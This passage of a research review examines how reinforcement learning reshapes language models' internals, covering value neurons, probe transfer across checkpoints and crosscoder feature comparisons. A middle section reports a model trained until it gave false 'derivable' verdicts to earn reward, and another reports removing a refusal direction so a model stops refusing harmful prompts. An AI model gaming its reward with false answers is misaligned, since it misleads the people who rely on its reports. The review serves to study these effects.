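The value neurons' lead of 0.05 over question length is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues report the neurons' scores at the best pruning ratio, which probably makes them a little too high. They used 80% of the data for training, which would leave 100 MATH500 questions for testing. With so few questions, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05. They also didn't test whether value neurons and question length together predict better than length alone.

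These scores are averages over layers 2 to 4, near the start of the network. By then, only a few layers could have brought information from the rest of the question into the last prompt token, so simple properties such as length or topic could explain much of the probes' results. In Di Cicco's study of code, by contrast, layer 30 was most often the best for predicting success.

At the end of the response, where prediction is easier, the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8 in four models, even after heavy pruning.

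### What happens when the value neurons are removed?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model needs these neurons. They set the top 1% in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2% without any changes. For comparison, they zeroed random neurons and three other selections:

- neurons chosen by the same pruning method from a probe that predicts the next token
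- neurons with the largest weights in part of the layer
- neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that takes both weights and activation sizes into account

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
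| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%. The drop is far too large to be chance, since 500 questions give a standard error of about two percentage points. The model clearly depends on these neurons, but that may not be because they carry an estimate of success. A model that lost only this estimate should still solve many easy problems, because it could carry out the steps without it. Such a low accuracy suggests that zeroing the neurons disrupted something more basic.

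Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have selected neurons that normally have very large values, which the rest of the network depends on for other reasons. The Wanda results make this more plausible, because disabling neurons in layer 3 that were chosen without any information about reward lowered the model's score by 27 points.

Zeroing is also a crude way to remove information. Suppose a neuron's value always stays between 49 and 51, and this variation reflects the chance of success. Setting the neuron to zero removes that information, but it also gives later layers a value they never normally receive. Setting it to its average of 50 would remove the same information with much less disruption. On Countdown, the intervention instead added a probe's direction to the hidden state, and it had no clear effect on accuracy.

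Four further controls partly address the objection about large values. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues zeroed four other sets of neurons that earlier research had linked to extreme activations or other unusual roles. Zeroing one set, known as "rogue dimensions", lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, and zeroing each of the others changed it by two points or less. Zeroing value neurons lowered it by 38.2 points. However, Xu and colleagues didn't try these controls in layers 3 and 5, where zeroing value neurons did the most damage.

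To check whether the neurons are specific to reward, Xu and colleagues zeroed them in layer 2 and tested other tasks:

| Test set | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2% | 37.0% | −38.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 52.8% | −40.2 |
| ARC | 82.2% | 66.2% | −16.0 |
| PopQA (facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% | +3.6 |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% | −3.0 |

Zeroing the neurons in this layer didn't break the model completely, since it could still recall facts. But reasoning problems usually need much longer answers, which gives general damage more chances to cause an error. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, 99% of 10-token answers would avoid one, but only 61% of 500-token answers would. Asking the damaged model to copy a long passage would help show whether it has trouble with reasoning or with any long output.

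Layer 2 was also where zeroing value neurons hurt MATH500 performance least. The same change in layer 5 might hurt factual recall much more.

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report its findings.

### Neurons that follow changes in value

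Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Xu and colleagues looked for neurons in language models that similarly respond when a step of reasoning changes the chance of success.

Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and sampled several continuations from the end of each one. The share of correct continuations estimates the value at that point. If 30% succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph gets a label of about +0.5. They trained another small network to predict these labels from the average activations in each paragraph. They kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, then pruned this probe in the same way.

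Pruning again had little effect on the Spearman correlation between predictions and labels. But the correlation was weak, with a mean of 0.281 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, which includes smaller changes in value, the mean was 0.152. Some layers may have considerably higher correlations than the mean.

The paper shows one neuron, number 1517 in layer 5, whose activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Selected examples are weak evidence, but the same neuron was among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of maths problems. A neuron chosen in advance would rank that high by chance only about 1% of the time.

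These predictions helped guide a search. Each of three models wrote four versions of the next paragraph at each step and continued from the one the probe scored highest. Their average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when choosing by the model's own estimate of whether a version was correct.

Meta tuned one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with supervised examples and DPO. Its accuracy was 54.6% with the probe and 46.3% with random choice, although a majority vote over complete answers reached 54.2%. A usable signal about individual steps therefore doesn't seem to require RLVR. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat this test on base models, so it can't show whether tuning strengthens the signal.

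Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers also disrupted the pattern of neuron 1517 much more than zeroing random ones did. The researchers take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron work together. But zeroing just 1% of value neurons can almost stop a model from solving problems, so zeroing 20% might disrupt other later neurons just as much.

### Are value neurons in the same place before tuning?

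Xu and colleagues tested whether value neurons exist before RLVR by training value probes on a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models tuned from it with RLVR, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero. They compared the models' lists of value neurons by intersection over union, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They averaged the results over layers 2 to 4.

| Neurons kept | Expected by chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | The two tuned models |
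|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

An overlap of 0.283 between two lists of 36 neurons means that about 16 neurons are on both, compared with less than one expected by chance. At every pruning ratio that Xu and colleagues report, each tuned model overlaps more with the base model than with the other tuned model. We would expect this if both tuned models inherited value neurons from the base and then changed in different ways. It is evidence against the idea that RLVR creates the whole set from scratch.

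The other 20 neurons may differ because the probes are unstable, rather than because tuning replaced them. Two probes trained on different answers from the same model might also agree on only 16 neurons, in which case the overlap would not be evidence that tuning moved the signal. Xu and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the difference between the base and tuned models comes from tuning.

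The two tuned models share about 14 value neurons. If each had kept a random 16 of the base model's 36, they would have about 7 of those in common. Perhaps all three probes rely on the same core group, or perhaps both RLVR runs made some of the same new neurons useful for predicting value. Counting the neurons that appear on all three lists would help distinguish these explanations.

A core group might also reflect how the probes select neurons, for example if they tend to select neurons with certain activation sizes. The next-token probe's neurons overlapped with value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. This is some evidence against that explanation, because it shows that the procedure doesn't pick the same neurons whatever the probe is trained to predict. But all three value probes used MATH500, so they could still share neurons that track a question's length or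 topic.

The overlap test also can't show whether tuning made the signal more predictive, because Xu and colleagues don't give an AUROC for the base model. The neuron lists don't record whether a high activation predicts success or failure, so two probes could use the same neuron in opposite ways. Because each comparison is within the same layer, the test would not detect a signal that became stronger in layer 20.

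The best evidence about how tuning affects different layers comes from Lugoloobi and Russell's GRPO run, where probes for human-rated difficulty improved most clearly in the middle layers. No published study seems to have compared probes for a model's own success at every layer of a base model and its RLVR-tuned version.

Qwen-2.5-7B and SimpleRL-Zoo would be a good pair for such a study. Researchers could sample several sets of answers from each model, then fit new probes at every layer, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning. Differences between probes from the same model would show how much the signal's location varies by chance. Researchers could then probe both models on the same text with the same labels to see whether tuning moved the signal by more than that chance variation.

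## Does a probe fitted before reinforcement learning still work afterwards?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Tuning can change the direction of a success signal while leaving it at the same layer and token position, so the old probe may fail even though one fitted after tuning would work.

Researchers check whether reinforcement learning has changed how a model encodes its chance of success by comparing the weights of the old probe with those of a new one. They also use probe transfer, which means applying the old probe to the tuned model without refitting it. On Countdown puzzles, the old probe captured most of the rise in AUROC without refitting. The two methods often lead to different conclusions, because probes with very different weights can produce almost the same scores.

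### Why probes with different weights can agree

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁|·|w₂|)

It is 1 if the probes have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Two probes can score answers similarly even when their weights point in very different directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. One probe uses only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, so its weights are (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.98. If the coordinates are jointly normal, the probes will rank a random pair of answers the same way about 94% of the time.

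Two probes can also have a high cosine similarity but produce very different scores. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 50. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.20 because the second coordinate dominates the second probe's score.

Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the hidden states, Σ, solves both problems:

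cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so it is 0.98 in the first example and 0.20 in the second. If the question is whether the old probe works on the tuned model, Σ should come from that model's hidden states.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the weighted cosine on probes for several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It applied a probe trained on one dataset to a second dataset, and compared it with a probe trained on the second. The weighted cosine between the two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROCs, and the plain cosine for 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test with other layers, models and subjects. The weighted cosine always accounted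 for at least 93% of the variation, while the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6%. Both papers moved probes between datasets within one model, but the same mathematics applies to moving them between checkpoints.

### From weighted cosine to AUROC

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also explain why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the difference between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread within each class. If the classes are equally common and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the weighted cosine with that probe is s/√(4 + s²), so both measures depend only on *s*.

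| Separation *s* | AUROC | Weighted cosine with the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

These values lie close to a straight line, with the AUROC rising by about 0.058 for every 0.1 of weighted cosine.

That line doesn't apply to many success probes, because even the best probe at the end of a prompt separates successes from failures only moderately well. If *z* is the best probe's separation, the full formula is:

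cos_Σ = (s/z)·√((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4))

If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.84, *z* is about 1.41, and an old probe with a weighted cosine of 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.66. With the same cosine, the old probe's AUROC would be 0.79 if the best probe were almost perfect. The relationship between cosine and AUROC also changes when one class is much more common than the other, as happens when tuning makes a model succeed on most questions.

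Computing the weighted cosine requires a new probe, and fitting that probe requires labels for the tuned model. A researcher who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the cosine can't replace a transfer test. It is more useful for explaining a result, for example by showing whether the old and new probes rank questions in the same way.

### A rotated direction, a shifted intercept or a larger gap

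Tuning can change a probe's scores in three main ways. Suppose the probe, before tuning, gives wrong answers an average score of −1 and right answers an average of +1, with a spread of 1 in each class and a cutoff at 0. The table shows what each change would do, assuming normal distributions and equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Change | Average scores (wrong, right) | Old probe's accuracy | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
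|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, +1 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All scores shift by 2 | +1, +3 | 58% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The gap doubles | −2, +2 | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| The direction rotates by 60° | −0.5, +0.5 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.92 |

If all of the old probe's scores shift by the same amount after reinforcement learning, the probe still ranks answers as well as before and needs only a new intercept. The ideal model of reinforcement learning predicts this shift, which would support the reuse hypothesis. A larger gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers would support sharpening along an existing direction, provided that the text and labels are the same at both checkpoints.

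A change in the probe's direction does not by itself support any of the three hypotheses, so a low cosine similarity between the old and new probes is not evidence that reinforcement learning created the signal. If the new probe also scores higher than the old one did before tuning, the signal has both changed direction and become easier to decode.

### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to the R1-Distill model and the developer's instruction-tuned model, both trained from that base. The probes' 450 training prompts included safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and unsafe questions with similar wording.

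Tsatsos also measured rotation, as the angle between the directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one before and after tuning.

| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled (rotation) | AUROC on instruction-tuned (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
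| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

Probes fitted before reinforcement learning worked about as well afterwards, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. New probes did only slightly better on the tuned models, raising AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033. The results were similar on a separate set of prompts, where AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The old probe still works partly because AUROC falls slowly as the angle between the old and new probes grows. If both classes were round clouds, a 35° rotation would leave the old probe with cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation that a new probe finds. For the distilled Llama model, that would lower the AUROC from the new probe's 0.930 to about 0.89, close to the old probe's measured 0.897. In all four families, the old probe kept more of the distilled model's separation than expected from the angle, perhaps because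 part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness either. Tsatsos didn't measure how much the weights of two probes fitted on the same model differ.

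### Truth transfers, but refusal doesn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that probes for truth transferred similarly well. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and with Meta's Instruct model. Each prompt contained two true and two false example statements, followed by a new statement to classify. The probe was the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements at the last token. Du and colleagues fitted it on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

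| Test statements | Base probe on base | New probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base probe did better than the new probe on three datasets and worse on the other three. The base probe can do better because both probes are tested on a dataset outside their training data. On the supervised model, the two probes were within 2.2 percentage points of each other on every dataset.

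Adding the old direction to the tuned models' hidden states, or subtracting it, also changed their "true" and "false" answers about as effectively as using the tuned models' own directions. The effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change. This is better evidence for reuse than decoding alone, because it shows that the direction can influence behaviour both before and after tuning.

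The result was different for refusal. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They removed this direction from the Instruct model's hidden states to stop the model from refusing harmful prompts, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones.

| Direction used on the Instruct model | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
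|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| From the supervised model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, and it had low cosine similarity with both tuned models' directions. But adding the base direction to the supervised model made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so it mostly learned to refuse in post-training. Tsatsos's harmfulness probe, fitted on the same base model, had a slightly higher AUROC on the same Instruct model. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the information that distinguishes harmful prompts but changed how the model acts on it. Similarly, an old success probe could stay accurate after reinforcement learning even if a different direction controls whether the model retries or stops.

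Tuning can also change how well a probe generalises to other tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on ordinary kinds of truth and tested whether they could detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Likewise, a success probe fitted on trivia might still work on trivia after tuning but transfer less well to arithmetic than before.

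### How far does RLVR move the hidden states?

None of those tuned models isolates the effect of RLVR. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested one SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoint from each family, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The hidden states of these checkpoints had barely changed. For each prompt, the average cosine between the base and tuned states was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The old harmfulness probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

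Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because a model that has hardly changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. They do show that an old probe can keep working simply because its inputs are almost the same. But the prompts were harmful and harmless requests, while the training was on mathematics. The hidden states might change more on mathematics problems, as they did in the informal GRPO run on arithmetic.

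*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives another reason to expect transfer. It approximates a tuned model's output scores by extending the base model's scores in a straight line, which works well only if the model's features change little. The KL divergence between the tuned model and the approximation was 0.042 for a version of Qwen3-8B-Base tuned with GRPO on mathematics, and 17.9 for a version with supervised tuning on mathematics and code. Their training data also differed, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference. The test also compared only outputs, and the same outputs can come from different hidden states.

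Xu and colleagues found partly different value neurons in a SimpleRL-Zoo model and its base model. Tuning is a less likely reason for this difference if the hidden states of SimpleRL-Zoo models also barely change on mathematics problems.

### When the model stops giving the right verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov took a probe fitted before reinforcement learning and tested it after the training had greatly changed the model's behaviour. In each logic puzzle, the model gets some facts and rules and must say whether a goal can be derived from them. It supports an answer of "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that can be derived. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with further supervised tuning on such puzzles, so it was already far from a base model.

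The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0.6 for answering "derivable" without one. In one run, answering "underivable" with a valid list earned 0.621. The starting model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so on an underivable puzzle the correct answer earned about 0.48 on average, while a false "derivable" always earned 0.6. After 100 steps of GRPO, the model answered "derivable" on almost every underivable puzzle.

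The probe was a logistic regression at the last token of the prompt. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted it on the starting model with 70% of a set of 800 puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. They used only the starting model to choose layer 27 for puzzles with two-level proofs, where the probe was 99% accurate, and layer 29 for three-level proofs, where it was 90% accurate. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models, and also fitted a new probe on each one.

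Each underivable puzzle was a derivable puzzle with one element of a rule changed. The two versions had the same length and number of rules, so the probe couldn't tell them apart by those features.

The table shows five of the runs on two-level puzzles. The first column compares the average reward for trying to justify "underivable" with the reward for a false "derivable", using the starting model's success rate.

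| Reward ratio | Correct verdicts on underivable puzzles | New probe's accuracy | Old probe's accuracy | Old probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
| 0.95, random reward | 0% | 98.8% | 59.6% | 0.981 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

In the first run, the old probe's accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC shows that it still separated most derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Across the ten two-level runs in which honesty collapsed, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the model now did.

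Six of these ten runs used a control reward that rewarded the verdict "underivable" at random, at the starting model's success rate, without checking the list. The other four used the checker for both verdicts, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.916 to 0.976, so the main result doesn't depend on the random-reward runs.

Runs in which the model stayed honest are another control, because they had similar amounts of reinforcement learning. In those runs, the old probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate with its original cutoff. One model fell to 6% correct verdicts on underivable puzzles and then recovered to 68%. At the end of its training, the old probe had an accuracy of 91.2% and an AUROC of 0.998. The shift in scores was therefore associated with the model's false verdicts rather than with reinforcement learning in general.

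On the harder three-level puzzles, the old probe's AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953 in the six collapsed runs, compared with about 0.97 in the runs from the same starting model that stayed honest.

### What did the old probe detect?

In the collapsed two-level runs, the old probe's scores for underivable puzzles averaged between +2 and +13, compared with −9 to −18 in the honest runs. Derivable puzzles in the collapsed runs still averaged higher, at +22 to +27, so a new cutoff would fix many of the probe's mistakes. If every score had moved by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed near 1.0 in every run, but it did not, so the signal along the probe's direction had also become somewhat weaker.

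One possible explanation is that the old probe detected both the truth and the model's upcoming verdict. The starting model gave the correct verdict on about 99% of underivable puzzles, so truth and verdict almost always matched when the probe was fitted. After training, they differed on nearly every underivable puzzle. The part of the score that followed the verdict would have moved towards "derivable", while the part that followed the truth would still have ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones. At layer 25, the old probe's AUROC was still at least 0.99 in all ten runs, which would fit this explanation if the model forms its verdict mainly in later layers.

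The model's uncertainty could also explain some of the result. It might still have given "underivable" a slightly higher probability on puzzles that were underivable, even though it never chose that verdict. Comparing the probe's predictions with the model's probabilities for the two verdicts would show whether the hidden states contain information that the output probabilities don't.

The experiment supports reuse for information about whether a puzzle is derivable, which is different from whether the model is likely to succeed. Before training, the model's verdict was usually right on both derivable and underivable puzzles, so the puzzle's type would have been a poor predictor of whether the verdict was correct. After the collapse, the verdict was right on derivable puzzles and wrong on underivable ones, so the two labels became almost the same. A probe for correct verdicts could therefore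 have gone from weak to excellent without any new information in the hidden states. If researchers compared only probes fitted separately before and after training, it would look as if training had created that information.

We also can't tell from the truth which underivable puzzles the model can justify. To predict that, we would need a probe for whether the model's list will be valid, tested only on underivable puzzles.

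### Old probes for correctness after RLVR

Bottman and Oblomkov describe a related experiment in which Nabi (2026) found that GRPO preserved the accuracy of newly fitted probes but rotated their direction. The rotation alone doesn't show that the old probe would fail, as the results for the harmfulness probes demonstrate. They also describe an experiment in which Shi and colleagues (2026) found that supervised tuning made models worse at saying "I don't know", although probes fitted on the base model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

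Whether a probe fitted before reinforcement learning still works afterwards can depend on how training uses it. Fel and colleagues (2026) found that such a probe remained largely reliable even when training used its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. But on Countdown, the probe stopped tracking correctness when its score was the only reward.

No published study seems to have fitted a probe to predict a base model's own success at the end of the prompt, then tested it on a model trained from that base with RLVR alone. The Countdown study is the closest, since it tested whether a probe for a model's own correctness still worked after training on verifiable rewards, but it didn't start from a base model.

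## Does reinforcement learning add new features or reweight old ones?

A probe tests for one signal that a researcher chose in advance. Other methods split the hidden states of the original and tuned models into thousands of features, each a direction in the space of hidden states that ideally represents one concept, and identify the features that appear only after tuning. If reinforcement learning rarely adds features, it seems less likely to have created a success signal, although none of these methods directly tests whether it did.

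### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder, like the ones Marks and colleagues trained on preference-tuned models, splits the hidden states of a single model into features. A crosscoder does this for two models at once:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their hidden states at the same layer and token.
2. An encoder turns the two hidden states into one list of feature strengths. Both models share this list, and most of its entries are zero.
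3. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one per model. To rebuild a model's hidden state, the crosscoder multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder vector for that model and adds up the results.
4. Training reduces the error in both rebuilt states, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

If *f* is a feature's strength and *d* its decoder vector, the usual penalty is

λ·Σ f·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

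where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over all features. After training, the relative length of the two decoder vectors indicates which model uses the feature:

R = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A feature is shared if its R is near 0.5, specific to the tuned model if R is near 1, and specific to the base model if R is near 0. For example, a feature with a decoder length of 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model has R = 0.75.

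R compares only lengths, so it would stay at 0.5 if tuning rotated a feature's direction without changing its length. R also can't show whether later layers respond to the feature differently after tuning.

### How a shared feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature seem specific to the tuned model.

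The penalty can shrink a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and contributes a vector of length *a* to a model's hidden state. Training minimises (a − d)² + λd, where *d* is the decoder length. This gives d = a − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 2.0 in the tuned model gets a decoder length of 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model gets zero. R is then 1, although the base model also has the feature, with a contribution one fifth as large.

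The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this split, because it is the same for a single feature with both decoder vectors as for two equally strong features with one each.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the tuned model's decoder vector for each supposedly new feature and measured how well it explained the base model's hidden states. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, without penalising decoder lengths, largely avoided these problems.

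A crosscoder can also miss features that really are new. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) note that small, rare changes hardly affect the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the two models share. Their version adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the models. They tested it on narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe a false fact, but not on RLVR. The same bias could matter for RLVR, since Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning from a base model hardly changed the hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts.

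### Supervised tuning and GRPO from the same base

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare training by imitation with training by reward. They fine-tuned two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model.

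They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base, using 400 million tokens. Half came from general text and half from reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1.

R peaked near 0.5 after both kinds of tuning, so most features were shared. After supervised tuning, many features had R above 0.8, and some were close to 1. A noticeable number were close to 0, and the tuned model seemed to have dropped these. After GRPO, few features were near either extreme. A crosscoder for all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

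These crosscoders use the penalty that can make shared features look new. The penalty may have inflated the number of new features after supervised tuning, especially if that tuning greatly strengthened features that were weak in the base model. It's a poor explanation for the small number after GRPO, because it would make that number larger. The bias that Kassem and colleagues describe is a better explanation, since it could make a crosscoder miss small changes made by GRPO.

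The size of the updates may also matter. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised tuning, 50 times the 10⁻⁶ they used for GRPO. Supervised tuning might add fewer features at a lower learning rate. The crosscoder was also trained on text that included none of the GRPO model's writing, so it could have missed features that are active mainly in that model's own solutions.

Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 features with the highest R through five checkpoints. With supervised tuning, many features stayed on the list, whereas with GRPO the list changed almost completely until late in training. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features with the same number in separate crosscoders need not correspond. Few features had an R far from 0.5 after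 GRPO, so small errors could also change which 50 rank highest.

### Do the strengthened features cause the improvement?

The GRPO models also improved on some questions outside mathematics. To find the features behind this improvement, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They selected features that were stronger in the GRPO model at the last token and kept only those that appeared on all five general test sets. This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

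Setting these features to zero in the GRPO models made them fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Fixing the features at a high value in the base models made them answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't activate it.

The choice of questions makes both results hard to interpret. The GRPO model got every selected question right, so any disturbance could only lower its score, and the base model got every one wrong, so any disturbance could only raise its score. All these questions are multiple-choice, so even random guessing would produce a gain:

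| Test set | Expected from random guessing | 4B base, features amplified | 7B base, features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The SciQ gains are larger than guessing would give. But on LogiQA and PIQA, the two sets that Shi and colleagues kept out of feature selection, the amplified models did no better than guessing. Amplifying random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect depends on the selected features.

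### One feature for tool use

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools in a fixed format. In this pair, a single feature assigned to the tuned model had a very large effect on behaviour.

Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model before training. In one version, 819 of the 8,192 features could affect only the tuned model's reconstruction, another 819 only the base model's, and the rest could affect both. The researchers ranked the tuned model's own features by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. Strengthening the top-ranked feature at layer 13 raised the share of prompts on which the tuned model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points (95%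 interval from 48 to 82).

This doesn't show that the base model lacks the feature, because the design forces the feature's decoder vector for the base model to be zero. The feature would be labelled specific to the tuned model even if the base model had something similar. The best single feature from an ordinary crosscoder gave 47.5 points, and its interval of 27 to 68 overlaps the first feature's interval. Together, 33 features gave 70 points.

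The shared features also carried some information about tool use. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model named a correct tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from zero, although it never produced the required format. The same replacement raised the tuned model's score from 19% to 50.1%, averaged over 48 crosscoders. Tool use in this model is therefore easy to change even without choosing a feature, which makes the 65-point gain less surprising.

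The features reserved for the tuned model mostly respond to formatting, such as the markers around a tool call. Reinforcement learning may add a few features for a new output format while leaving most others unchanged, which would fit both this result and the one from Shi and colleagues. Shportko and colleagues studied one pair of models, with 40 prompts per steering test, and didn't look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use. They say they don't claim that reinforcement learning created the ability.

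### Feature changes on easy and hard problems

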